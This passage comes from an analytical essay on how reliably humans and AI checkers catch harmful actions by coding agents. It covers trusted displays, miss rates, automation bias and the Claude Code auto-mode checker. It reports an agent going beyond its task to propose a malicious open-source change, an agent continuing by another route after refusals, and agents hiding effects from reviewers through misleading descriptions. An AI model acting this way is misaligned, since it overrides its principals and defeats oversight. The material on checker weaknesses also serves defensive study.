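*I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) makes part of this analogy exact by adapting the graph to AI agents. It requires that the service accept an honest person's approval, and that it never accept an approval unless the person saw a request for that exact action and agreed to it. The paper proves that no system can meet both requirements if everything between the person and the service passes through a computer the agent controls. A trusted device makes it possible to meet both, but only if it has suitable links to the person and the service.

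A trusted button is not enough on its own. Breckenridge and colleagues point out that pressing it shows that the person agreed, but not what they agreed to. An agent that controls the screen can display one action while the device signs another. A security key with a button but no screen therefore fails their test, as does a passcode sent by email or text message. A hardware wallet, a small device made to hold cryptocurrency keys, can pass with the right software because it has its own screen and buttons.

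These devices also add to the trusted base. The researchers' prototype phone app relies on the phone's operating system to stop other apps from tampering with the approval screen, and on Google or Apple to certify the phone. Their hardware wallet version needs a smaller trusted base. Neither version establishes that the person made a good decision, and the researchers explicitly leave out whether people understand requests or approve them without thinking.

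The analogy is weakest where it relies on the user comparing what the device shows with what they intended. A bank customer already knows what payment they want, so they only have to compare two short texts. A reviewer didn't write the agent's change and has no correct copy to compare it with, so they must judge whether the change suits the task. The safest method in the table, entering the whole action on a trusted device, doesn't work for review either, because the reviewer would be doing the agent's work.

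### The trusted path

*Extending the Trusted Path in Client-Server Interaction* quotes the Orange Book's definition of a "trusted path", a mechanism that lets a user communicate directly with the trusted computing base. Only the user or the trusted computing base can activate it, and it "cannot be imitated by untrusted software". One example is pressing Ctrl+Alt+Delete before logging in to Windows. Ordinary programs can't intercept that combination, so the login screen that follows comes from the operating system.

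Ordinary application windows give no such assurance. Programs on Microsoft Windows typically receive clicks and keystrokes as messages that other programs can simulate, so a click doesn't prove that a person clicked. An approval request in the agent's own chat is even further from a trusted path, because the agent writes the question and can also write to the channel that carries the answer.

Trusted paths cost money to build and maintain. Android used to offer one in which a protected part of the processor drew a confirmation prompt and signed a record of what it had displayed. Breckenridge and colleagues report that Android dropped it because of low adoption and high maintenance costs, and they would like it to return.

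### Summary, raw action or independent record

A trusted path delivers a display intact, but someone still has to decide what it contains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* treats the amount of information at the moment of decision as one of six ways approval mechanisms differ. Who or what produces that information also matters.

An agent's own summary is usually the easiest thing for the reviewer to read, but relying on it puts the agent in the trusted computing base, which AI control tries to avoid. In the email example, the guarantee would depend on the agent mentioning the blind copy.

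The raw action is the exact command or code change. If independent software displays it, the reviewer no longer depends on the agent's description. But the reviewer then has to work out what the action will do, and the text may not contain enough information. For example, a command that runs a script can show the script's name without showing its contents. Kodathala and colleagues cite a report of approvals where a file link led to a different location from the one shown in the dialog.

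An independently produced record comes from a trusted program that works out the action's effects and describes them. In the design by Kodathala and colleagues, a gateway on a separate machine builds an approval card from the call the agent actually made. For the email, the card's title names both recipients and a warning line counts them. The agent's explanation appears in a box marked as untrusted. Different actions must always produce different cards. A card showing only a payee and an amount would break this rule, because two payments with the same payee and amount could differ in other ways. The people who write the gateway become part of the trusted base, since they decide which effects the card includes.

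Kodathala and colleagues compared these cards with the agent's descriptions, using 15 language models as approvers. In the email example, all 15 approved the action when they read the agent's description and refused it when they read the card. Over the whole test, they caught 30% of attacks with the descriptions and 98% with the cards. With the cards, they also refused 16% of harmless actions that resembled attacks, mostly because of placeholder text in the test material. In a separate test, a simulated approver compared the card with the task, and the success rate of attacks that relied on false descriptions fell from 54% to 3%. The results show that the cards contained information the descriptions lacked, but because no people took part, they don't show how often a person would notice it.

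The same experiments found no measurable benefit from a second device over a confirmation that trusted code displayed on the agent's own machine. This is compatible with the impossibility proof, which concerns a machine the agent has taken over completely. If the trusted code on the agent's machine stays intact, it can serve the same purpose as a second device, but a company that doubts the code will stay intact needs the separate device.

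### What PerMIT assumes about its display

*PerMIT*, the design for protecting an agent's memory, depends heavily on what it shows the user. An agent may store text that an attacker wrote in a web page or file. *PerMIT* gives the main model an opaque label in place of such text. Before the agent can use a stored value in a sensitive action, a gate shows the user the exact value, its source and the user's original instruction. The user then accepts or rejects the value.

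The design's guarantees assume that these displays are faithful, which puts whatever draws them in the trusted base. If they are faithful, the attacker doesn't control the user's decisions and a few other assumptions hold, every value that reaches a sensitive tool is one that the user typed or approved. A further theorem limits how hidden text can influence the agent. Take two runs, ρ₁ and ρ₂, that start in the same state with the same typed inputs, random choices and timing, but different untrusted text in memory. Let DT be the complete record of displays and decisions in a run, and Beh everything the agent does. Then

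DT(ρ₁) = DT(ρ₂) ⟹ Beh(ρ₁) = Beh(ρ₂).

So the hidden text can change the agent's behaviour only by changing what appears on the display or what the user decides there. Defenders can concentrate on that one place, but the guarantee fails if it is compromised.

An approval in this design also applies beyond the action that prompted it. It authorises an exact value for a particular tool, with no limit on task, purpose or time. If a user approves an address for one email, the agent can use it in a later email without asking again. The display was accurate when the user approved the address, but it couldn't show what the later email would say.

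### Records that are too long to read

Raw records are too long for reviewers to read in full. The payment company's reviewers have 3.6 minutes per change, and an agent can generate far more logs in a day than anyone could read. A person or program therefore has to shorten the record, and the guarantee then depends on that person or program.

The company can choose what it trusts to produce the information the reviewer sees. A simple program can extract a complete list of certain facts, such as every file that changed or every recipient of an email. If the policy is that no change touches the card-payment folder, the list of files is all the reviewer needs, and the program that makes it is much easier to check than a language model. Using a second model to write a summary for the reviewer would add that model to the trusted computing base.

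The company could also treat the summary as untrusted and link each sentence to the part of the record that supports it. A reviewer or a program could then check each sentence against the record, much as the simple algorithm in Lampson and colleagues' design checks evidence from untrusted servers. This check catches false statements but not omissions. In the email example, every sentence of the agent's description would pass, but a complete list of recipients next to the summary would reveal the blind copy.

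In *PerMIT*, a separate model with no access to tools searches memories too large for the main model to read. The system can also produce summaries in a fixed format, but it still stores them as untrusted. The user approves an exact value at the gate without having to read the whole memory. This works well for an address or an account number but helps less with a 2,000-line code change, where the reviewer may need to see every line.

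Grouping related actions into one decision is another way to reduce the burden. *IsolateGPT*, one of the systems in the survey of approval mechanisms, does this while keeping each action visible, so the reviewer is interrupted less often but has as much to read as before. For long code changes, the payment company could restrict the agent to changes that a reviewer can read in the time available, though this would slow the work. If it relies on summaries instead, it needs to measure how often they leave out something harmful and include that figure in the guarantee's failure rate.

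## How accurately people review AI actions

A reviewer who sees exactly what an agent is about to do can still decide wrongly. A company needs to know both the reviewer's miss rate and the false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless actions the reviewer refuses, because anyone can get a miss rate of zero by refusing everything or a false alarm rate of zero by approving everything.

### Trading misses for false alarms

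Psychologists who study radiologists and airport screeners analyse these errors with signal detection theory, which uses two measures. Sensitivity is how well an observer can tell targets from everything else, and the criterion is how much evidence the observer requires before reporting a target (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*).

In the simplest version of the theory, each action gives the reviewer an impression of danger, which is a number x. For harmless actions, x varies around 0. For harmful ones it varies around a higher value, d′, which measures the reviewer's sensitivity. Both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the reviewer refuses any action for which x is above a threshold k. If Φ(a) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a, then

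miss rate = Φ(k − d′)

false alarm rate = 1 − Φ(k).

A stricter reviewer has a lower k, so they miss less but raise more false alarms. Reducing both errors at once requires a larger d′, which means the reviewer needs better information, more time or more skill.

In an experiment with approval prompts, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 unpaid volunteers to approve or refuse 12 actions each. Half the actions broke the user's instructions, sometimes in ways that only earlier steps revealed. In one scenario, the agent asks to send an approved auditor a file that it built from data the user said not to send.

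Volunteers who saw a conventional prompt with a short description approved 66 of 120 unsafe actions and refused 10 of 120 harmless ones. Those who saw the user's instructions and a full log of the agent's steps approved 39 unsafe actions and refused 15 harmless ones. Putting these rates into the formulas gives a d′ of about 1.3 with the short description and 1.6 with the log, while k falls from about 1.4 to 1.15. The extra information made people better at telling unsafe actions from harmless ones, and also stricter.

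The table shows what a reviewer with a d′ of 1.6 could achieve by changing only the threshold.

| Harmless actions refused | Harmful actions approved |
|---|---|
| 1% | 77% |
| 5% | 52% |
| 12.5% | 33% |
| 30% | 14% |
| 50% | 5% |
| 77% | 1% |

These figures are illustrations, because they rely on the bell curves and treat 20 volunteers as one person, but they do show that stricter reviewers reject more good changes. If the payment company's agent proposes 300 changes a day and nearly all are harmless, a reviewer who wants to miss only 14% of the harmful ones will send back about 90 good changes every day, which few managers would tolerate for long.

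Better information also made decisions slower. The median decision took 16.3 seconds with the short description and 38.6 seconds with the log. Hossain and colleagues also tried a display that summarized the combined effect of the agent's steps in one sentence. Volunteers using it decided in 33.2 seconds and approved 29 of 120 unsafe actions, compared with 39 with the log. After adjustment for differences between people and scenarios, the improvement was 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point deterioration, so the summary may have made no difference to unsafe approvals.

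### One dangerous command among routine prompts

In that study, half of the actions were unsafe. Developers working with a coding agent see dangerous commands much less often, and Anthropic ran an experiment closer to those conditions with its own agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes how the company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew that they were in a coding study and were being evaluated, but not what the study measured.

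Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous could run, because only the displayed text had changed.

Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked the command, a miss rate of 86.4%. Testers who saw the command early in a session blocked it about 17% of the time, while those who had already answered 50 or more prompts blocked it about 5% of the time. With a sample this large, chance is unlikely to have moved the overall rate by more than about two percentage points.

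The result may overstate or understate how often people miss dangerous commands in real work. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so a bad command couldn't harm anything of theirs. A developer whose own unsaved work is at risk might read more carefully. But people often take more care than usual when they know they are being evaluated, and the planted commands were clearly dangerous. More testers would presumably have missed subtler ones.

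Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 13.6% rate could mean that about one tester in seven read every prompt, or that every tester read about one prompt in seven. Hiring the careful people would help a company only in the first case. For the same reason, the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, and those who had answered 50 prompts before the planted one may have been quicker or less careful from the start.

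Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for the testers, so the experiment can't separate poor sensitivity from a lenient threshold. If they refused 3% of harmless prompts, which is roughly how often Claude Code's users refuse prompts of all kinds, their d′ would be about 0.8. That is low, but it may be misleading because d′ comes from a model of how people weigh evidence. That model is a poor fit for someone who clicks "approve" without reading and so forms no impression of danger.

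Anthropic also had a commercial interest in this result, which it published in the announcement that made an automated checker the default for many customers. It reported that the checker had blocked 89% of the same commands. That doesn't make the count of 143 wrong, but another research group should repeat the experiment before anyone treats 13.6% as a general rate for human reviewers. The figure also comes from typical users clicking through prompts, not specialists examining one important change. In the same announcement, Anthropic recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when the stakes are high, such as for changes to production infrastructure.

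### What a 97% approval rate can show

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93% and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Careful reviewers would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless, so a high approval rate does not by itself show that users are careless.

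If reviewers see a million prompts, 100 of them dangerous, and catch 13.6% of the dangerous ones, they stop about 14 and let about 86 through. At the late-session rate of 5%, they let 95 through. If reviewers with the 13.6% catch rate also refuse enough harmless prompts to bring total refusals to 30,000, their approval rate is 97%, and only about one refusal in 2,200 stops anything dangerous. If they caught all 100 dangerous commands and treated the harmless ones as before, their approval rate would fall only to 96.99%. The approval rate is almost the same for a very good reviewer and a very bad one, so a company can't use it to estimate the miss rate.

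Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they do read some of what the agent shows them. But people reject plans for many reasons other than danger. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about why they step in. The most common reason, which 65% gave, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. A high rejection rate for plans shows that users care what gets built, but it is weaker evidence that they would notice a dangerous step.

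Wu and colleagues also asked the developers how often they approved seven kinds of action without close review, and 64% often did so for at least one kind. The share was lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files, at 21%, and highest for using the internet or connected tools, at 36%. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. For the payment company, a good record in code review is therefore weak evidence that someone will read command prompts carefully.

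Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to help either. Among developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how much each person used agents. Some other difference between the groups probably explains it, since learning about incidents is unlikely to make people careless. The one encouraging habit was inspecting a line-by-line comparison of old and new code. Developers who did this were less likely to approve four kinds of action without close review, including destructive commands. These findings rely on self-reports, and the sample, drawn from LinkedIn and a paid survey site, doesn't represent developers in general.

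Many users have turned off some or all permission prompts. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. Many of these rules let Claude run any program in a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything. About 62% had either turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

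Clicking "don't ask again" changes the user's role in the trusted base from approving single commands to setting a policy, so a mistake affects every later command the rule covers. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* describes such choices as reducing fatigue while silently widening what the system trusts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), the study Rashidi cites, examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of the incidents. In 80 of these the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information to judge the action; some incidents involved both. The reports can't show how often review fails, because nobody files a report when it works. They do suggest that when a guarantee that "a human approves every action" fails, it is often because no human is reviewing the actions.

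Software shouldn't treat a long run of approvals as permission for more. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examines how software practitioners decide whether to approve an agent's actions, argues that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. One practitioner refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still within the limit. People who have had that experience may reasonably conclude that refusing isn't worth the trouble.

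### Why people miss rare dangers

People are worse at finding things that seldom appear. In the classic demonstration, *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images resembling baggage X-rays. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites this result alongside similar findings for driving hazards, letters and medical images.

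The main cause is a shift in the criterion, which is how much evidence observers need before they report a target. Caruso and colleagues report that earlier work consistently found little change in sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from non-targets, but that observers demand more evidence as targets become rarer, so misses rise and false alarms usually fall. According to a leading theory, observers also give up searching sooner. A developer might likewise need a stronger reason to refuse a command and spend less time looking for one.

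This shift isn't simply laziness. Suppose that one command in 10,000 is dangerous, that a reviewer has a d′ of 1.6, and that letting a dangerous command through costs B times as much as refusing a harmless one. If p is the share of commands that are dangerous, the threshold that minimises the total cost is

k = d′/2 + (1/d′) × ln[(1 − p)/(pB)].

With B equal to 1,000, the best threshold is about 2.24. A reviewer who used it would refuse 1.3% of harmless commands and miss 74% of dangerous ones. Even if a miss were 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, a reviewer using the best threshold would still miss 21% of dangerous commands and would refuse 21% of harmless ones. Telling such a reviewer to "be more careful" may only shift their threshold, so that they miss fewer dangerous commands but refuse more harmless ones, as in the table above. The company would gain more from raising d′, or from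 a policy that keeps dangerous commands from reaching a prompt.

Training doesn't stop people from missing more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal breast screening workload over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. This is especially good evidence because both settings used the same cancers and the readers were specialists doing their ordinary job.

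Dangerous commands may be much rarer than the 1% of the laboratory experiment. In the example of a million prompts, they make up 0.01%. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs studied how well people find very rare items, using millions of searches from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of forbidden item. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

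*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce the low-prevalence effect, including making people answer more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that worked was giving people short bursts of searches with frequent targets and feedback on their answers. Those bursts also raised false alarms, so they probably worked by making people more willing to report a target. The failure of paired searching matters for AI review because a worried company would naturally add a second approver. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* also describes the effect as stubborn, though researchers are still trying remedies such as planted test items.

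These numbers may not apply directly to approval prompts. Some laboratory misses are slips of the hand by people who have got used to answering "no target", and they can often catch the mistake if allowed to correct their last answer. A short delay before an approved command runs might help for the same reason. Feedback also matters. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments on road hazards and blood cells in which rarity made people more reluctant to report a target only when they learned after each answer whether it was right. In some classification tasks without feedback, rarity instead led people to count more things as targets. Developers get uneven feedback, since harmless commands visibly work while the damage from a bad one may stay hidden for weeks. It is hard to say which pattern that would produce.

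The rarity of unsafe actions may partly explain why reviewers stopped a smaller share of them in one approval experiment than in the other. Volunteers with the conventional prompt stopped 45% of unsafe actions when half of all actions were unsafe, while Anthropic's testers stopped 13.6% when one action among dozens was unsafe. The experiments also differed in their tasks, participants and instructions, so they can't show how much of the gap is due to rarity.

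### Long sessions and familiar prompts

Attention also declines with time. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, Mackworth (1948) had observers watch a pointer move in small steps around a blank clock face for two hours and press a key whenever it jumped twice the usual distance. They missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each later half-hour.

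An approval prompt stays in view, unlike the signal in Mackworth's clock test. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes the same difference between early vigilance experiments, whose signals vanished quickly, and screening images, which stay in view until the expert moves on. A tired developer can't miss a prompt by looking away for a second, but can answer it without reading it. The low rate among Anthropic's late-session testers may therefore be due less to failing eyesight or concentration than to a habit of pressing the same key.

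Habituation is the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) measured it with brain scans and eye tracking as people saw the same computer warnings over a five-day working week. Attention fell with repetition and recovered only partly overnight. In a three-week field experiment, people who installed apps on their phones heeded permission warnings less and less as the weeks passed, but the decline was much smaller when the warnings' appearance changed. The field experiment is closely relevant to coding agents because it tested permission requests and tracked the same people over time.

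People can also acquire the habit of accepting prompts by using other software. Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to Accept?*, showed variants of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The more a dialog resembled a software licence agreement, the more readily people accepted it. Users may therefore accept an agent's prompt out of habit the first time they see it if it looks like every other "Allow?" box.

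Warnings can work. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) examined more than 25 million browser warnings shown during ordinary use. Chrome users clicked through about 70% of warnings about a site's encryption, but fewer than a quarter of warnings about malicious software and fake websites. The encryption warnings often appeared on harmless sites, so users had some reason to distrust them. A coding agent that asks permission for every routine command gives users the same reason to distrust its prompts.

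### Reviewing with an AI's advice

A company might give the reviewer an AI model's opinion on each action. This raises the reviewer's sensitivity when the advice is good, but bad advice can make a person miss something they would have caught alone. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite evidence that it is wrong.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested for automation bias in a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. For half the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for the doctors whose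 advice contained no errors. The trial was small and used written cases rather than patients, but it suggests that training alone is not a sufficient defence against automation bias.

Advice has also helped on a much larger scale. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to ordinary screening or screening with AI. In ordinary screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI arm, software scored each mammogram for risk, sent most to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and marked suspicious areas. Radiologists with the software found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 without it. False alarms were only slightly more common (1.5% against 1.4%), and there were 44% fewer readings. The combination clearly raised sensitivity to rare targets, but because the software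 both advised the radiologists and decided how many would read each mammogram, we can't tell how much of the gain came from advice.

Whether a model's advice helps reviewers depends on how often it is wrong about harmful actions and how readily reviewers follow it when it is wrong. Suppose a reviewer misses 30% of harmful actions alone, 5% when a model correctly warns of danger, and 60% when the model wrongly calls the action safe. If the model is wrong about a share w of harmful actions, the reviewer's overall miss rate is 0.05(1 − w) + 0.60w. This is lower than 30% as long as w is below about 45%, so even mediocre advice would help. But if an uncooperative agent can choose actions that the model misjudges, w could approach 100%, and the reviewer would do better without the advice.

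The way an adviser presents its findings also affects how well people review AI actions. Hossain and colleagues cite work by Grunde-McLaughlin and others (2026) in which an interface helped people find errors in agents' records faster but also increased their false confidence. They also cite earlier studies in which explanations made people rely on AI too much unless the explanations made its answers easier to check.

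People who work with good advice may lose some of the skill they need to work without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced software for spotting growths in the bowel. It compares examinations that experienced doctors carried out without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The study didn't assign doctors or patients at random, so changes in workload or in the patients could account for some of the fall.

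For the payment company, loss of skill would matter most if the checker broke down or someone switched it off. The company would then rely on its reviewers' unaided judgment, and the miss rate it measured before buying the checker might no longer apply. We have little reason to assume that programmers would lose skill at the same rate as endoscopists, but a company can measure the loss by periodically testing its reviewers without the checker.

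### A maintainer who refused

In one recent incident, human review succeeded against an agent that was trying to get a harmful change accepted. People might be expected to do badly in this situation, since only 2.7% of the 303 participants in the experiments of *Are You Sure?* (2026) recognised that an agent was deceiving them.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well several of them could carry out cyberattacks. It had deliberately given them internet access and disabled some of their safety filters. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 went beyond its task and proposed a malicious change to a real open-source program. The program's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, rejected it. AISI found no evidence that this or the agents' other unauthorised actions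 caused real-world harm.

The maintainer had help from the person who raised the alarm, whom Reuters (2026) identified as Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student in Texas who had been looking for open-source projects to contribute to. Demir posted a warning, but replies insisting that the change was harmless made him wonder whether he was wrongly accusing someone. He asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot, which supported his suspicion. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), he also ran the code in an isolated environment, so he didn't have to rely on the chatbot's answer alone. The maintainer then rejected the change for security reasons.

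This task was very different from answering the fiftieth prompt of the afternoon. Demir had one suspicious change to review, as much time as he wanted, a way to test what the code did, and no deadline that depended on accepting it. Those conditions probably explain more of the outcome than any general human ability to catch agents. This is also a single case, and it came to light partly because the attempt failed, since a maintainer who doesn't notice a malicious change can't report it.

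AISI credited human judgment and ordinary good practice with stopping the worst outcomes in its own incident, but said that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on "human vigilance" rather than on a technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. Even that vigilance was partly luck, because the program's security depended not only on its maintainer but also on a student who happened to be improving his CV that week, and whom nobody would have listed as part of its security.

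## What an AI checker adds to the trusted base

A company can have a second model check each of the agent's actions. An AI checker can keep pace with an agent and doesn't get bored. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, the automated checker blocked dangerous commands at the same rate however long the session had lasted. But once a guarantee depends on the checker's verdicts, the trusted base includes the checker and the people who trained, instructed and tested it.

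### Filtering, advising and deciding alone

The payment company could use a checker as a filter, as an adviser or as the only judge. A filter lets changes merge at once unless it flags them, and a reviewer looks at the flagged ones and can release any that seem harmless. An adviser gives an opinion on every change but leaves the decision to the reviewer. Models that criticise or debate another model's work are a special kind of adviser. A checker that is the only judge blocks each change or lets it merge without involving a reviewer.

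In each case the company comes to depend on several new things:

- the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, which nobody can inspect line by line
- the training data, since the model may fail to recognise a kind of harm that the data lacked
- the instructions that tell the model what to block, which can have the same gaps as any written policy
- the threshold, meaning how much evidence of danger the checker needs before it flags a change
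- the labelled test cases that the company uses to measure the checker's miss rate
- the provider, which runs the model and can replace it with a version that the company has never tested

The checker must also receive the action that will actually run, for the same reason that a reviewer must see it.

How much the guarantee depends on these parts varies with how the checker is used. When the checker filters, a harmful change that it doesn't flag merges without anyone looking at it, so the threshold and the labels behind it matter a great deal. The reviewer is still in the trusted base, because they can release a harmful change that the checker correctly flagged. When the checker advises, the reviewer can catch its mistakes, so the guarantee depends on the model only as far as reviewers follow its advice. Automation bias suggests that they often follow it more than they realise. When the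 checker decides alone, the reviewers' miss rate no longer matters, and every harmful change the checker misses merges.

When an AI checker replaces the human reviewer, the human judgments move to the people who write the checker's instructions, set its threshold and label its test cases. These people decide in advance, as do those who write a fixed list of permitted commands.

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews actions "instead of you", according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. The product's documentation, quoted in Willison's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), describes this model as reading the conversation and deciding whether each action matches what the user asked for. The user's request therefore works as part of the security policy, so a vague request makes that policy vague. Administrators can also tell the checker which code repositories, storage areas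 and internet domains their organisation trusts, according to Anthropic's configuration guide. Listing the wrong storage area is much the same kind of error as entering the wrong clearance in an Orange Book system.

Auto mode keeps only some of the rules that users had already set. Rules that always refuse an action, or always ask about it, still run before the checker. But auto mode sets aside any rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary programs, since such a rule would let commands skip the checker. Nearly half of active users had set such a rule, so the provider has in effect overruled their decision.

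### How often harmful actions get through

Let m be the share of harmful actions that the checker misses. Let a be the share of those missed actions that a person also approves, and r the share of correctly flagged harmful actions that the person approves anyway. If the person sees everything and has the final word, as with an adviser, the overall miss rate is

m × a + (1 − m) × r.

The other arrangements are special cases. If the checker decides alone, nobody can catch its misses or undo its blocks, so a = 1, r = 0 and the miss rate is m. If the person sees only flagged actions and can release them, then a = 1 and the miss rate is

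P(checker misses) + P(checker flags) × P(person releases) = m + (1 − m) × r.

The company could also give the checker and the reviewer a veto each, so that an action goes ahead only if both allow it. Then r = 0 and the miss rate is

P(checker misses) × P(person misses, given that the checker missed) = m × a.

The condition "given that the checker missed" matters because multiplying the two ordinary miss rates gives the correct combined miss rate only if the checker's errors and the person's are independent.

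All three quantities can be estimated from Anthropic's experiment, because the company compared the testers' decisions with the checker's on the same 1,053 commands. The checker blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers blocked 6 that the checker allowed. The other entries in the table can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
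| Checker blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Checker allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

These counts give m = 11.0%, a = 94.8% and r = 85.4%. The next table applies the formulas to these values. Its results are calculated from Anthropic's published figures, not measured, since Anthropic didn't test the combinations. The calculation assumes that people would behave exactly as the testers did.

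| Arrangement | Formula | Dangerous commands missed |
|---|---|---|
| The person decides and ignores the checker's advice | m × a + (1 − m) × r | 86.4% |
| The checker decides alone | m | 11.0% |
| Either can block | m × a | 10.4% |
| The person sees only flagged commands and can release them | m + (1 − m) × r | 87.0% |

If either the testers or the checker can block a command, together they stop 89.6% of the commands, compared with 89.0% for the checker alone. The difference is six commands that only the testers blocked. The testers caught 14.6% of the commands the checker caught but only 5.2% of those it missed, so their errors were not independent of the checker's. If the errors had been independent, both would have missed about 100 of the same commands rather than 110, and a gap that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Some of the commands presumably looked harmless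 to both the testers and the checker.

The 5.2% figure is based on only six catches, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. Even so, it is the figure that matters to a company that wants a reviewer as a backstop, because a reviewer with a good overall score may mainly be catching what the checker would have caught anyway. A specialist who caught half of the checker's misses would cut the joint miss rate to 5.5%, regardless of how they did on the cases the checker caught.

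With the filter, only 13.0% of dangerous commands stay blocked, the worst result. This is slightly below the 13.6% that testers blocked without a checker, because testers using the filter can undo the checker's correct decisions but never see the commands it missed.

A flag would probably change how people behave. The testers saw the dangerous command in an ordinary prompt, among dozens of others. Flagged commands come with a warning, interrupt people less often, and are much more likely to be dangerous, which should all make people stricter. How much stricter depends on how often the checker raises false alarms. Suppose that one command in 10,000 is dangerous and the checker flags 89% of those. If it also flags 1% of harmless commands, only about one flag in 113 is correct, and users may learn to dismiss flags as they did browser warnings about encryption. If it flags 0.1% of harmless commands,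 about one flag in 12 is correct.

A careful reviewer who wrongly released just 5% of the flagged dangerous commands would still raise the miss rate from 11.0% to 15.5%. Companies accept these additional misses because, without releases, every false alarm would stop legitimate work.

### Where people come back in

Claude Code's checker mostly decides without the user. When it blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the job or asks the user for permission to go ahead. If the agent asks, the arrangement becomes a filter with releases, and the system's safety again depends partly on the user's answer. Anthropic makes releases harder for what it calls "hard denies", such as sending secrets outside the organisation. To carry out one of these actions, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

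The product also returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, so that the checker's mistakes don't halt work. This puts the user back in the trusted base, along with whoever chose those limits, in sessions where the checker has repeatedly blocked the agent's actions as dangerous. If 5% of dangerous commands came after such a fallback and users missed 95% of them, as testers did late in their sessions, the overall miss rate would be about 15% instead of 11%. A run of blocks might make users more alert than that or just more impatient, and a company can't find out which by measuring only the checker.

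The checker also depends on information from other software. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, spent two weeks testing auto mode with simulated attacks on coding sessions. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the checker more context, such as whether a repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work. The miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On a set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the improved checker caught about half of those the earlier version had missed and missed about 2% of those it had caught. This is good evidence of improvement, but the software that supplies the extra context is now in the trusted base too. If that software reports a public repository as private, the checker may approve a leak even if its reasoning is sound.

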